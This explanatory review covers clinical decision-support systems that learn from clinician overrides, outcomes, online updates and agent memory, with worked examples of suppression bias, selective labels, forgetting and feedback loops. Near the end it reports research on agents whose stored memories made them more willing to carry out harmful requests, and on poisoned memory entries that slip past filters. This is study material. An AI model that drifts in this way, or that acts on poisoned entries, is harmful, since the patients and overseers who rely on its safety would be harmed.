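Weighting clinicians differently is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops making correct recommendations because they are difficult to carry out. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor because they lack experience with it. A system that counts every clinician equally follows the majority and learns to recommend referral to a cardiologist instead.

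Weighting can reverse this. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a capability of 0.2, as in the paper, and the other 15 have a capability of 0.9. As a simplified vote in which each clinician counts β(k) times, with β₁ set to 1, the result depends on β₀:

| β₀ | 35 clinicians who override | 15 clinicians who accept | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | Survives |
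| 0.5 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | Disappears |

The result changes when β₀ passes 0.325. The drug and the patients are the same in both rows, so the correction depends on weights that someone must choose. Singh and colleagues adopted the straight-line formula for convenience and left the values of β₀ and β₁ open.

The recommendation is harder to overturn under their full training formula than in this vote, so the result depends as much on the formula as on the weights. The formula uses β twice, once inside σ and again as a weight on each record, so a clinician's influence grows with the square of β. With β₀ at 0.5, the totals become about 17 against 29 and the recommendation survives. It would disappear only if β₀ exceeded about 1.13.

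The system also needs an estimate of each clinician's capability, which it would at first base on credentials, specialty and years of experience. The study of ear images partly supports this approach. When clinicians rejected the model's diagnosis, junior residents were right in 8 of 48 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and professors in 11 of 26. Junior residents' overrides deserved less weight, but professors' overrides were no more reliable than senior residents', and the numbers are small.

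Weighting by capability can also do harm. If the drug were wrong for these patients and the 35 less experienced clinicians had noticed, the same arithmetic would leave the bad recommendation in place.

### Passive acceptance and shared bias

The vote above treats all 15 acceptances as considered judgements. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so that clinician's acceptances carry almost no information. If 6 of the 15 acceptances came from clinicians like this and the system could ignore them, the first row of the table would become 10.5 against 9, and the system would no longer make the recommendation.

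The system can't identify clinicians who passively accept its recommendations until enough outcomes have accumulated to show that their acceptance isn't a reliable sign of good care. In the meantime, their acceptance reinforces whatever the system already recommends. This problem is worst in the first weeks, when the system has little else to learn from.

Capable clinicians can also share a bias, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital or absorbed the same local habits. Giving their overrides extra weight then makes the system adopt their error faster than equal weighting would. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect some groups of patients more than others. If experienced doctors override recommendations more often for minority patients without a clinical reason, the system could learn to recommend different care for them, and the proposal doesn't yet include a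 fairness constraint to prevent this. Comparing the system's recommendations with guidelines and with other hospitals might expose the problem, but checking for internal consistency would not.

### What outcomes can't settle

Outcomes should in principle show whether the clinician or the software was right. But a hospital sees the outcome only of the action that the clinician took. If a doctor rejects advice to biopsy a kidney, nobody learns what the biopsy would have found. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. (Treatment can also alter the outcome, so that a successful response to an alert makes the alert look false.)

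Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied an extreme version of this problem. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. The patients then die, and nobody can know whether they would have woken up. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had an unknown outcome because doctors limited treatment or another fatal event intervened. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover learns largely to predict when doctors stop treatment.

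As a substitute, the researchers used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Bringing their model closer to these estimates generally made it less accurate for the patients whose outcomes were known. The experts may also be wrong, and no later observation can correct them.

Confounding is a second problem with comparing accepted and overridden recommendations, because the two groups of patients may differ from the start. Suppose a drug has no effect. Of 200 patients, 100 are fairly well and have a 10% risk of hospital admission, while 100 are frail and have a 30% risk. Clinicians follow the recommendation to start the drug for 80 of the healthier patients and 20 of the frail ones, and refer the rest instead. The expected admission rate is 14% among patients who get the drug and 26% among the others. The drug would therefore appear to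 prevent nearly half of admissions, and the recommendation would pass the outcome check.

Statisticians can compare patients with similar recorded severity, and Singh and colleagues consider such methods essential to their scheme. But these methods adjust only for what is in the record. In a context override, the clinician acts on information missing from the record, so the comparison is least reliable where the clinician may have had the best reason to depart from the advice.

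Some outcomes never reach the system either. Patients change insurers or go to another hospital, and gradual decline at home may go unrecorded. Deaths and admissions are easier to capture, so a check based on them will miss slower harms.

### Recommendations that disappear

Once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the system loses feedback that might have shown that stopping was a mistake. Suppose the kidney software learns from repeated dismissals to stop alerting nurses about patients after heart surgery. Some of these patients will still develop kidney injury, but staff may treat it as an ordinary complication of surgery, with no ignored alert to investigate.

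The override monitoring that Thongprayoon and colleagues recommend would not detect this. Override rates would fall as the system got worse, because nurses can't override alerts the system doesn't show them.

Developers have already used overrides to remove alerts. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* (2024) describes a machine learning method that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which alerts clinicians would override, so that a hospital could filter them out. Its developers warned that some of the filtered alerts might be important. Experts often judge overrides inappropriate, so the method's accuracy in predicting overrides does not show how accurately it identifies unnecessary alerts.

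Singh and colleagues suggest that developers keep a list of the recommendations a system has stopped making, compare it with guidelines, and occasionally bring back low-ranked recommendations to test them against held-back cases. Clinicians would spend some time on advice that usually turns out to be poor, but without these checks the system cannot detect its error.

### Feedback in a deployed clinical agent

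Feedback can change a product without any automatic learning. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to consultations and drafts updates to the patient's record. Its maker, Canvas Medical, collected 107 comments from clinicians between September and December 2025. Staff investigated the comments, and engineers changed the agent's instructions, code and screen layout. They tested new versions on 823 cases before release.

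One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, the patient. The engineers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech recognition service better at telling voices apart, after which complaints of this kind fell to two.

Reports of errors fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These are shares of a small number of comments from early adopters, so they don't measure how often the agent made mistakes.

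The median score on the test cases rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, but the feedback was probably not the main reason. Three versions with revised instructions, data formats and detection methods scored no better than the original. Scores improved when Canvas Medical moved to newer language models, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this probably mattered more than their own changes. The feedback did help with problems that the test couldn't measure, such as confusing controls for pausing a recording. Canvas Medical funded the study, and several of the authors work for it.

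Some comments didn't point to a fault. Staff recorded seven cases that they resolved by explaining the product to users and six that led to an engineering fix. An automatic learner would have had to distinguish the two kinds of case by itself.

### Corrections that expire

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that software for outlining organs and lesions on scans should adapt immediately but temporarily to a clinician's correction. The paper reports no new data.

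Suppose the software outlines a kidney on a CT scan and includes part of the bowel. A radiologist redraws the edge on one slice, and the software adjusts itself to correct the other slices. A separate monitor checks each adjustment. The monitor's parameters stay fixed, so it never learns from the correction it is checking. If it rejects an adjustment, the software restores its previous state and either asks for a different correction or passes the scan to a person for full review. When the case ends, the software discards any adjustments it made.

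Zhu also wants the software to estimate beforehand whether a small correction could produce an acceptable outline. A click conveys very little information, so it can help the software choose between outlines it can already produce, but it can't make up for a scanner unlike any in the training data. In that case, the software should hand over the scan instead of asking the radiologist to keep clicking. Developers should also report how often the monitor reverses a change, since a monitor that never does may not be working.

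Lasting corrections go into a separate, shared memory, which developers update periodically in audited batches. It stores recurring kinds of error, such as an outline that spills into a bright neighbouring organ, because any one rare disease offers too few examples to learn from. A correction enters the shared memory only if several readers make it independently in similar cases. If only one reader makes it repeatedly, it affects only that reader's version, and the software discards a correction made only once when the case ends. When readers consistently disagree, the software sends similar scans for human review.

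Zhu admits that this rule would delay learning from a specialist who is the only person to recognise a problem. The rule also offers little protection against suppression bias, because it requires only that several people make the same correction, and the 35 clinicians who overrode the heart failure drug recommendation would easily have met that requirement.

The temporary adjustments change the software's behaviour in real time, and no person approves them first. Unlike unrestricted online learning, they have preset bounds, an automatic check and an end date. A mistaken correction could still spoil the rest of one patient's scan, but it would not carry over to the next patient's.

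## Continuous online learning step by step

Continuous online learning keeps every change it makes to the software, unlike Zhu's temporary adjustments, which last for only one case. Each prediction therefore depends on everything the software has learned since its release. The method and several of the ways it fails are simple enough to work through by hand.

### The update rule

The software repeats four steps for every patient. It makes a prediction, observes the outcome, computes a loss (a number for how wrong the prediction was) and changes each parameter so as to make that loss slightly smaller:

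w(t+1) = w(t) − η × gradient

Here w(t) is the parameter's value when patient t arrives. The gradient is the rate at which the loss grows as the parameter increases, and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

For the kidney model, the usual loss is −ln(p) if the patient develops the injury and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted risk. The gradient for each parameter is then (p − y) times that parameter's input, where y is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise. The input for b₀ is always 1.

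Suppose η is 0.01 and the model gives a patient a 20% risk. If she develops the injury, b₀ rises by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If she doesn't, it falls by 0.002. When one in five such patients develops the injury, b₀ stays roughly the same because the rises and falls cancel out. When only one in ten does, b₀ falls by 0.001 per patient on average, and the risk estimates fall without anyone deciding to lower them.

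The estimates come down slowly. If all the patients were alike and only b₀ could change, the estimate would take about 1,300 patients to fall from 20% to 12%. Raising η to 0.1 would cut this to about 130 patients, but then a single injury would move the next patient's estimate from 20% to 21.3%. A larger η makes the model respond more to chance as well as to real change, and no value of η avoids this trade-off.

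### Regret and the individual patient

Researchers usually judge an online learner by its regret, which is the extra loss it incurs compared with the best fixed parameters that anyone could have chosen in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ loss of w(t) on patient t − Σ loss of w* on patient t

Both sums run over T patients, and w* is the one set of parameters that would have done best on all of them together. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so the regret per patient approaches zero. (This is only a promise relative to w*, which may itself predict badly if no fixed parameters suit the whole period.)

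Because regret adds up everyone's losses, gains for many patients can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose the kidney software's updates reduce the loss by 0.02 for each of 9,900 patients. Over the same period, its risk estimate for 100 patients with a rare condition, all of whom go on to develop the injury, drops from 40% to 15%. The loss for each of them rises from 0.92 to 1.90. Total loss still falls by 198 − 98 = 100, or 0.01 per patient, so the software appears to have improved. But on a ward with a 20% alert threshold, nurses would no longer get an alert for any of the 100.

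### Online recalibration with a guarantee

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) develops a restricted form of online learning that limits how much worse it can perform, on average, than the original model. In the simplest version, the software leaves the original model unchanged and updates only a and b in the recalibration formula.

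Their method keeps a probability distribution over a and b instead of a single value for each. The distribution starts close to the values that reproduce the original model, and every outcome shifts it a little according to Bayes' theorem. A variant called MarBLR also assumes a preset chance at each step that the right values have changed.

Feng and colleagues distinguish two types of regret. Type I regret is the average increase in loss compared with leaving the original model alone, which measures the harm from updating too readily. Type II regret is the excess loss compared with the best series of updates in hindsight, which measures the harm from updating too slowly. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Developers choose the maximum Type I regret they will accept (5% of the original model's initial loss in most of the experiments), then set the starting distribution to keep Type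 I regret within that limit.

The researchers replayed 108,002 admissions to University of California, San Francisco hospitals from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). On a calibration index where zero is perfect, the locked model averaged 1.526, the basic method 0.693 and MarBLR 0.450. Recalibration alone hardly changed the AUC, but the AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.925 when MarBLR also blended in a second model that the software kept refitting to new data.

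The guarantee holds however patients change over time, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct and the model's predictions haven't altered them by influencing treatment. It covers only average performance. Feng and colleagues warn that the updated model can do worse than the original for a while, for example early on, when it has seen few patients.

The guarantee also does not cover each group of patients. In a simulation with two groups, MarBLR improved the index from 0.612 to 0.176 in the larger group and from 1.371 to 0.590 in the smaller one. But the smaller group fell further behind in calibration, as its index went from about twice the larger group's to more than three times as high. Giving each group its own correction narrowed the gap, though the larger group did somewhat worse than with a shared correction.

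A hospital could obtain a guarantee for each group by running a separate copy of the method in each, but a small group supplies fewer outcomes. For the basic method, the bound on Type I regret is proportional to (d/T) × ln(1 + T/d), where d is the number of parameters being updated and T is the number of patients. Ignoring constants, the bound for two parameters is 0.022 with 500 patients and 0.079 with 100. With 100 parameters and 500 patients it is 0.36, which is a weak guarantee given that the locked model's own average loss in the simulations was around 0.6. The guarantee is therefore useful for adjusting a few parameters on top of a model, but nearly useless for a neural network that updates all its weights.

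Updating a model may require changing only a few of its parameters. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports that, for self-updating COVID-19 survival models, changing the intercept alone worked almost as well as full logistic recalibration.

### When outcomes take weeks

A hospital that admits 50 patients a day and predicts their 30-day outcomes will make 1,500 predictions before the first result comes back. If a laboratory changes its units on 1 March and corrupts the inputs, the software will receive no outcome data that could reveal the fault until 31 March.

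Delay can also make the software overshoot. Suppose this hospital's model predicts 20% when the true risk has fallen to 10%, and η is again 0.01. The first 1,500 results all come from patients who received the old estimate, and each lowers b₀ by 0.001 on average. Together they lower it by 1.5, almost twice the 0.81 needed, and the estimate falls to about 5%. Developers can prevent this by recomputing each old prediction with the current parameters before calculating the step.

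Bad outcomes can be recorded before good ones. A death on day 3 is known on day 3, but nobody can record a 30-day survival until day 30. Software that learns from each outcome as soon as it is available will at first learn only from deaths and raise its risk estimates for everyone. It has to hold back the early deaths until the 30-day outcomes of all patients admitted on the same day are known.

When labels arrive late, online learning becomes more like periodic retraining. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) compared update schedules for a clinical model during the pandemic and found that updating when the software detected a shift in the data worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings allowed an update every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data, to leave time for outcomes to arrive. The updated model outperformed a locked one, but it could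 update only about three times a year, rather than after every patient. Automated insulin devices get feedback much sooner, with a new glucose reading every few minutes.

### Learning without labels

For many tasks, no label ever arrives. Nobody outlines the kidney by hand on every scan a hospital takes, so software that adapts to a new scanner has to work from unlabelled images. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained model to the unlabelled cases it receives in use. Some methods recalculate the averages that a neural network uses to standardise its signals. Others change the parameters to make predictions more confident. In self-training, the software trains on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.

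The kidney model illustrates the danger. Suppose its software labels a patient "injury" if the predicted risk is above 50% and "no injury" otherwise. Kidney injury is uncommon enough that nearly every patient falls below 50%, so nearly every pseudo-label is "no injury", and each one lowers b₀. With η at 0.01, a predicted risk that starts at 20% would fall to 10% after about 580 updates and 5% after about 1,660. The model would become steadily more confident that these patients will avoid injury, even though their true risk hasn't changed.

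*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the same process in image models, where repeated training on faulty pseudo-labels makes the model more confident in wrong answers until it collapses. A collapsed model may assign almost everything to a few categories, according to *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). Developers try to prevent this by ignoring uncertain predictions, penalising changes from the original parameters, or taking pseudo-labels from a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions. They can also reset the model from time to time.

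A model can adapt continuously without collapsing. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods on 256 batches of ordinary photographs with changing kinds of distortion and never reset them. None lost accuracy over the run, and one improved slightly, from 74.4% to 76.4%, when a distortion came back. However, a hospital would run its software for much longer than 256 batches, and on images where mistakes matter more.

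In medical imaging, the benefits of adaptation vary widely with the type of image. In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 methods on seven types of image, using software that outlines organs and lesions. They used the Dice score to measure how well the results overlapped with expert outlines. Fifteen of the methods beat the unadapted model on retinal images, but only six did on microscope images of bowel tissue. The most dependable method adjusted the images to look more like the training data. Such methods can leave the model's parameters alone, which suggests that some of the benefit of adaptation is available without changing the model.

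Averages mislead here too. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to each of 230 heart scans from an unfamiliar manufacturer's scanner, resetting it after every scan. The average Dice score barely changed (by 0.00006), but 58.7% of the scans had worse outlines after adaptation.

The researchers then built a check that measures how much the adapted outline differs from the original. It cancelled the adaptation for 130 scans and reduced the share made worse to 20.0%. The average score was 0.849, the same as without adaptation. On a set of prostate scans, the score was 0.739 with the same kind of check, compared with 0.738 without adaptation and 0.752 with one step of adaptation on every scan. The check therefore reduced harm mainly by cancelling adaptation, and on the prostate scans it also lost most of the benefit.

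Accuracy can also hold steady while calibration worsens. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared 16 adaptation methods with an unadapted model in 2,958 runs on tissue images. None raised the average AUC by more than 0.001, and four lowered it. In 54 runs, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value while the calibration error grew by more than 0.05, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Nearly all of these failures came from two methods that leave the main network unchanged, so the heat maps that show pathologists which tissue influenced a prediction stayed the same.

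### An alarm that learns what is normal

A bedside alarm that uses online learning can work as designed and still miss a patient. Normal readings differ between patients, so an alarm with one limit for everyone would sound all day for some of them. Letting the alarm learn each patient's baseline therefore seems sensible.

Suppose the alarm takes one reading a day and sounds if the reading is at least 20 units above the baseline. It then moves the baseline 10% of the way to the reading. This is the update rule with η equal to 0.1 and half the squared gap between the reading and the baseline as the loss.

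Now a patient begins to worsen by 1.5 units a day. After each reading, the baseline closes a tenth of the gap between itself and the reading, and by the next reading the patient has worsened by another 1.5 units. The gap grows until the tenth it loses equals the 1.5 it gains, so it settles at 1.5/0.1 = 15 and the alarm never sounds.

| Day | Reading above its starting value | Reading above the learned baseline |
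|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 21.0 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 45.0 | 14.4 |
| 60 | 90.0 | 15.0 |

An alarm with a fixed baseline would have sounded on day 14. The learning alarm misses any steady decline of 2 units a day or less, because 2/0.1 is 20. It would catch a sudden jump of 20 units, so it would pass a test that used only sudden jumps.

Over the first 30 days, this alarm's baseline differs from the day's reading by an average of 10.7 units, compared with 23.3 for the fixed baseline. The alarm does well by the usual measure of learning, but the ward staff wanted to know whether the patient was getting worse, and a baseline that falls with his readings can't show that.

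A preset bound on how far the baseline can move fixes most of the problem. If the baseline could move no more than 5 units without a nurse's approval, the alarm would sound on day 17. The hospital could also keep the fixed alarm running beside the learning one and accept more false alarms.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that learns from new patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of cases, so a change that improves its answers on new cases may make it less accurate on old ones. In the kidney model, learning from many elderly patients with infections in winter might shift the weights so far that the model does badly on young trauma patients in summer.

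In *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning*, Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in models that identify three types of white blood cell. They trained each model on four collections of images in turn, two from blood and two from bone marrow, then tested it on all four. The table gives the average accuracy over four training orders. The general network had learned from everyday photographs, and the pathology network from many tissue images.

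| Training method | General network (ResNet50) | Pathology network (UNI) |
|---|---|---|
| New images only | 60.2% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 61.8% | 80.9% |
| Replay of 40 stored examples | 68.8% | 85.7% |
| Synthetic replay with a second safeguard | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| All four collections at once | 87.9% | 92.8% |

With new images only, the general network's accuracy on collections it had already learned fell by an average of 35 percentage points.

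The penalty in the second row, elastic weight consolidation, adds a term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new cases + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much the results on the old cases depended on it. The penalty for changing a weight grows with Fᵢ, so the software can still freely change weights that mattered little for those cases. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The method appeals to hospitals because it needs no old data, but it barely helped in this experiment.

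Replay, which mixes old cases in with the new ones, worked better but requires keeping patients' images. Kumari and colleagues therefore stored only a summary of the numerical features of past images and generated artificial examples from it. They also penalised the new model for departing from the old one's predictions, the second safeguard in the table. With the pathology network, this came close to the performance of training on everything at once, but with the general network it fell ten points short.

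Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small separate set of weights, called an adapter, for each new hospital or scanner. Freezing preserves what the model learned earlier, and staff can remove an adapter that performs badly. But the software must select the right adapter for each patient, and training one adapter doesn't improve the others.

Language models can also forget what they learned earlier. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (2026) reports that models trained further on therapists' notes began to ignore instructions. The developers suspect this happened because the notes contained no instructions.

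Offline retraining can also cause forgetting. The chest X-ray models that Wu and colleagues retrained lost accuracy at their original hospitals in much the same way. But a team retraining offline can test the new version on old cases before release.

### Faulty and hostile data

In online learning, any error in the data can become an error in the model. Suppose a creatinine analyser reads too high over a weekend, and the kidney software records 100 patients in a row as injured when they weren't. With η at 0.01 and only b₀ changing, an estimate of 20% would climb to about 34%. After engineers repaired the analyser, it would take about 500 correctly labelled patients to bring the estimate down to 25%. A person preparing a dataset for offline retraining might well notice 100 consecutive injuries, but could miss a subtler fault.

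Someone could also corrupt the data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Offline retraining is vulnerable too, but an attacker has to get bad records past whoever curates the data. If the software learns from whatever it receives, anyone who can influence its inputs or recorded outcomes can influence its parameters.

Feng and colleagues' guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the data, but it covers only the loss measured against recorded outcomes. If the records are false, a model can match them closely and still be wrong about the patients.

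### Agents that learn through memory

A clinical agent built on a language model can change its behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. It saves notes about finished cases, and when a similar case comes up, the software retrieves the relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls this memory the agent's "write back channel".

Simpler systems do something similar. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes telemedicine software for rural Rajasthan whose main classifier has frozen weights. Staff add verified consultations to the examples that the classifier reads before each prediction, which changes its answers.

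An agent that keeps notes isn't locked as a whole, even if the model inside it is. Its notes can change while the model's weights stay fixed, so the same question can get a different answer next month. This brings back most of the difficulties of online learning.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how an agent's accuracy changes with what it stores in memory. Their agent answered 2,392 questions about hospital records by writing code, starting with 100 correct examples in memory. With this memory fixed, it got 16.9% right. When it stored every attempt, accuracy fell to 13.0%, because it copied its own past mistakes. When it stored only attempts that matched the correct answer, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old and weak, so the differences between these results matter more than the scores themselves.

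That strict check stood in for a human reviewer. Xiong and colleagues also tried a language model as the reviewer. It raised accuracy on the hospital questions to 31.4%, but a driving agent with the same kind of reviewer succeeded in 37.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% when its memory was fixed. An automatic release check can evidently do most of a human reviewer's work on one task and lower performance on another.

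A more recent health agent, HealthJev, uses a small model to decide which lessons to keep. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* that the stored lessons raised performance by an average of 13.3 percentage points on six tasks, including predicting readmission in diabetes and classifying images of the retina. The small model accepted 81.8% of the proposed lessons. On a test set where half the lessons deserved rejection, it agreed with the reference answers only 73.5% of the time. So the agent improved even though some bad lessons probably got through. The tasks used existing datasets and simulated patients, and the average gain doesn't measure the effect of a bad lesson in the cases where the agent applied it.

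*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent's errors can survive deletion. Suppose an agent stores the rule that rising creatinine after heart surgery is harmless. It stops recommending repeat tests for these patients, and its case records fill with patients who had no repeat test and no recorded injury. If staff delete the rule, the agent may read those records and write it again.

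Their alternative is to keep the case records but not the rules. The agent works out new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. In simulated household, shopping and science tasks, this gave a higher overall success rate than storing rules. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the records still carry the effects of earlier mistakes.

Memory can weaken an agent's safeguards even when nobody is attacking it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that had stored only harmless experiences and found that they soon became more likely to carry out harmful requests. None returned to its original level of safety. The change can be abrupt. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at the sixtieth round.

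Deliberate poisoning is harder to detect in a memory that keeps growing. As an agent acts on false entries, its behaviour shifts towards them and they stop looking unusual, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A filter that rejects unusual entries then fails as the bedside alarm does, because its baseline has shifted with the problem it is meant to detect.

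## When a model changes the data it learns from

A clinical warning is meant to change what happens to the patient. If the kidney software flags a woman as high-risk and her doctor stops a harmful drug in time, her record will show worrying test results but no kidney injury. A model later trained on records like hers learns that such results are fairly safe. In this feedback loop, the model's outputs change treatment, which changes the outcomes the next version learns from. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found that this effect can leave a new score miscalibrated when it replaces one that already guides treatment.

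### A warning that removes its own evidence

Suppose 1,000 similar patients arrive every six months, each with a 40% risk of kidney injury without treatment. The model alerts the ward when it estimates a patient's risk at 30% or higher. The alert leads to treatment that halves the risk, and nobody gets this treatment without an alert. At first the model correctly estimates 40%, so every patient gets an alert and 200 develop the injury instead of 400.

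The developers then retrain the model on these 1,000 records without accounting for treatment. It learns a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop and 400 patients develop the injury. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats.

| Six-month period | Model's estimate | Alerts | Injuries | Risk the next version learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
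| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |

The hospital averages 300 injuries per period when it could have had 200, although there has been no drift in its patients or equipment.

The cycle occurs only if the threshold lies between the treated and untreated risks. With a threshold of 15%, the retrained model would underestimate the danger but keep alerting. Keeping old records delays the cycle but doesn't end it. If the developers add 1,000 untreated patients from before the launch and never discard any records, the alerts first stop in the third period instead of the second. The estimate then moves between about 27% and 30%, and the alerts still switch on and off.

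The error can also settle at a constant level if doctors adjust treatment to the estimate instead of acting at a threshold. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, because doctors respond to that figure with milder treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%. Predictions then match outcomes, so each retraining produces the same score and the patient continues to get too little treatment.

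### Predictions that make themselves true

The opposite loop begins when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold care. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. It involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. The next version of the model learns from such deaths and puts survival at 0%.

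In the kidney example, the alerts stop, so the hospital eventually sees the untreated risk again. The ECMO loop doesn't correct itself, because transplant patients no longer get the treatment. Even if the technology improves, the records can't show that some of them would have survived.

A model can harm patients even as the usual measure of how well it ranks them improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Its model favours patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore go untreated and die sooner, which makes the model's ranking more accurate.

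Suppose the hospital treats 100 patients with each type of tumour, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. It then stops treating the fast group, and survivors in that group fall to 20 while the slow group's stay at 60. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more of the patients it ranked as less likely to survive have died.

The paper proves that if a treatment helps everyone, and a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUC can't fall. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, but in the paper's numerical experiments, some harmful models' AUC rose by more than 0.1 under ordinary treatment effects.

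The opposite happens with the kidney alert, where successful treatment of high-risk patients makes their outcomes more like everyone else's and lowers the AUC. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a change in AUC is good news without knowing how treatment changed. Calibration is no easier to interpret. If the kidney model predicts a 40% risk for flagged patients and 40% of them still develop the injury after launch, the model is perfectly calibrated even though it hasn't prevented any injuries.

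### How much performance retraining loses in simulations

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated these effects using data on 130,000 intensive care patients from Boston and New York. In the first experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten consecutive intervals and trained a model to predict death. To mimic clinicians using the model in the next interval, they changed some of that interval's correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained the model on the altered records. They set each version's threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

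When clinicians prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had predicted, one retraining reduced the model's specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, raising false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The AUC fell less sharply, from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly stabilised after one or two retrainings. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

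These figures probably overstate the damage from successful warnings alone, because the simulation also assumed that clinicians would neglect some patients the model called safe, and it changed 1% of the survivals in that group to deaths. In a unit with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die, preventing 5% of the 90 predicted deaths turns four or five deaths into survivals, while neglect turns about four survivals into deaths. The neglected patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold to include people like them, which produces more false alarms.

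The results at higher rates fit this explanation. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 without the loop, 0.48 when clinicians prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Raising the prevention rate tenfold made the loss of specificity only about one and a half times as large.

A locked model can also spoil the data used to train other models. In the second experiment, clinicians used a locked model to predict acute kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. At a 50% prevention rate, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury disappeared from the training data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

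A third experiment ran both models together. When clinicians acted on one model's prediction, they changed the patient's condition and could make the other's prediction obsolete. This invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions when clinicians followed 10% of predictions, and 5,841 when they followed 75%.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used 31,269 intensive care stays from 1996 to 2019 to simulate what happens when clinicians believe a model's wrong predictions. In the simulation, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, clinicians switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. A model retrained every year outperformed one that was never updated after 1997 when the simulation left out this effect, but did worse when the simulation included it.

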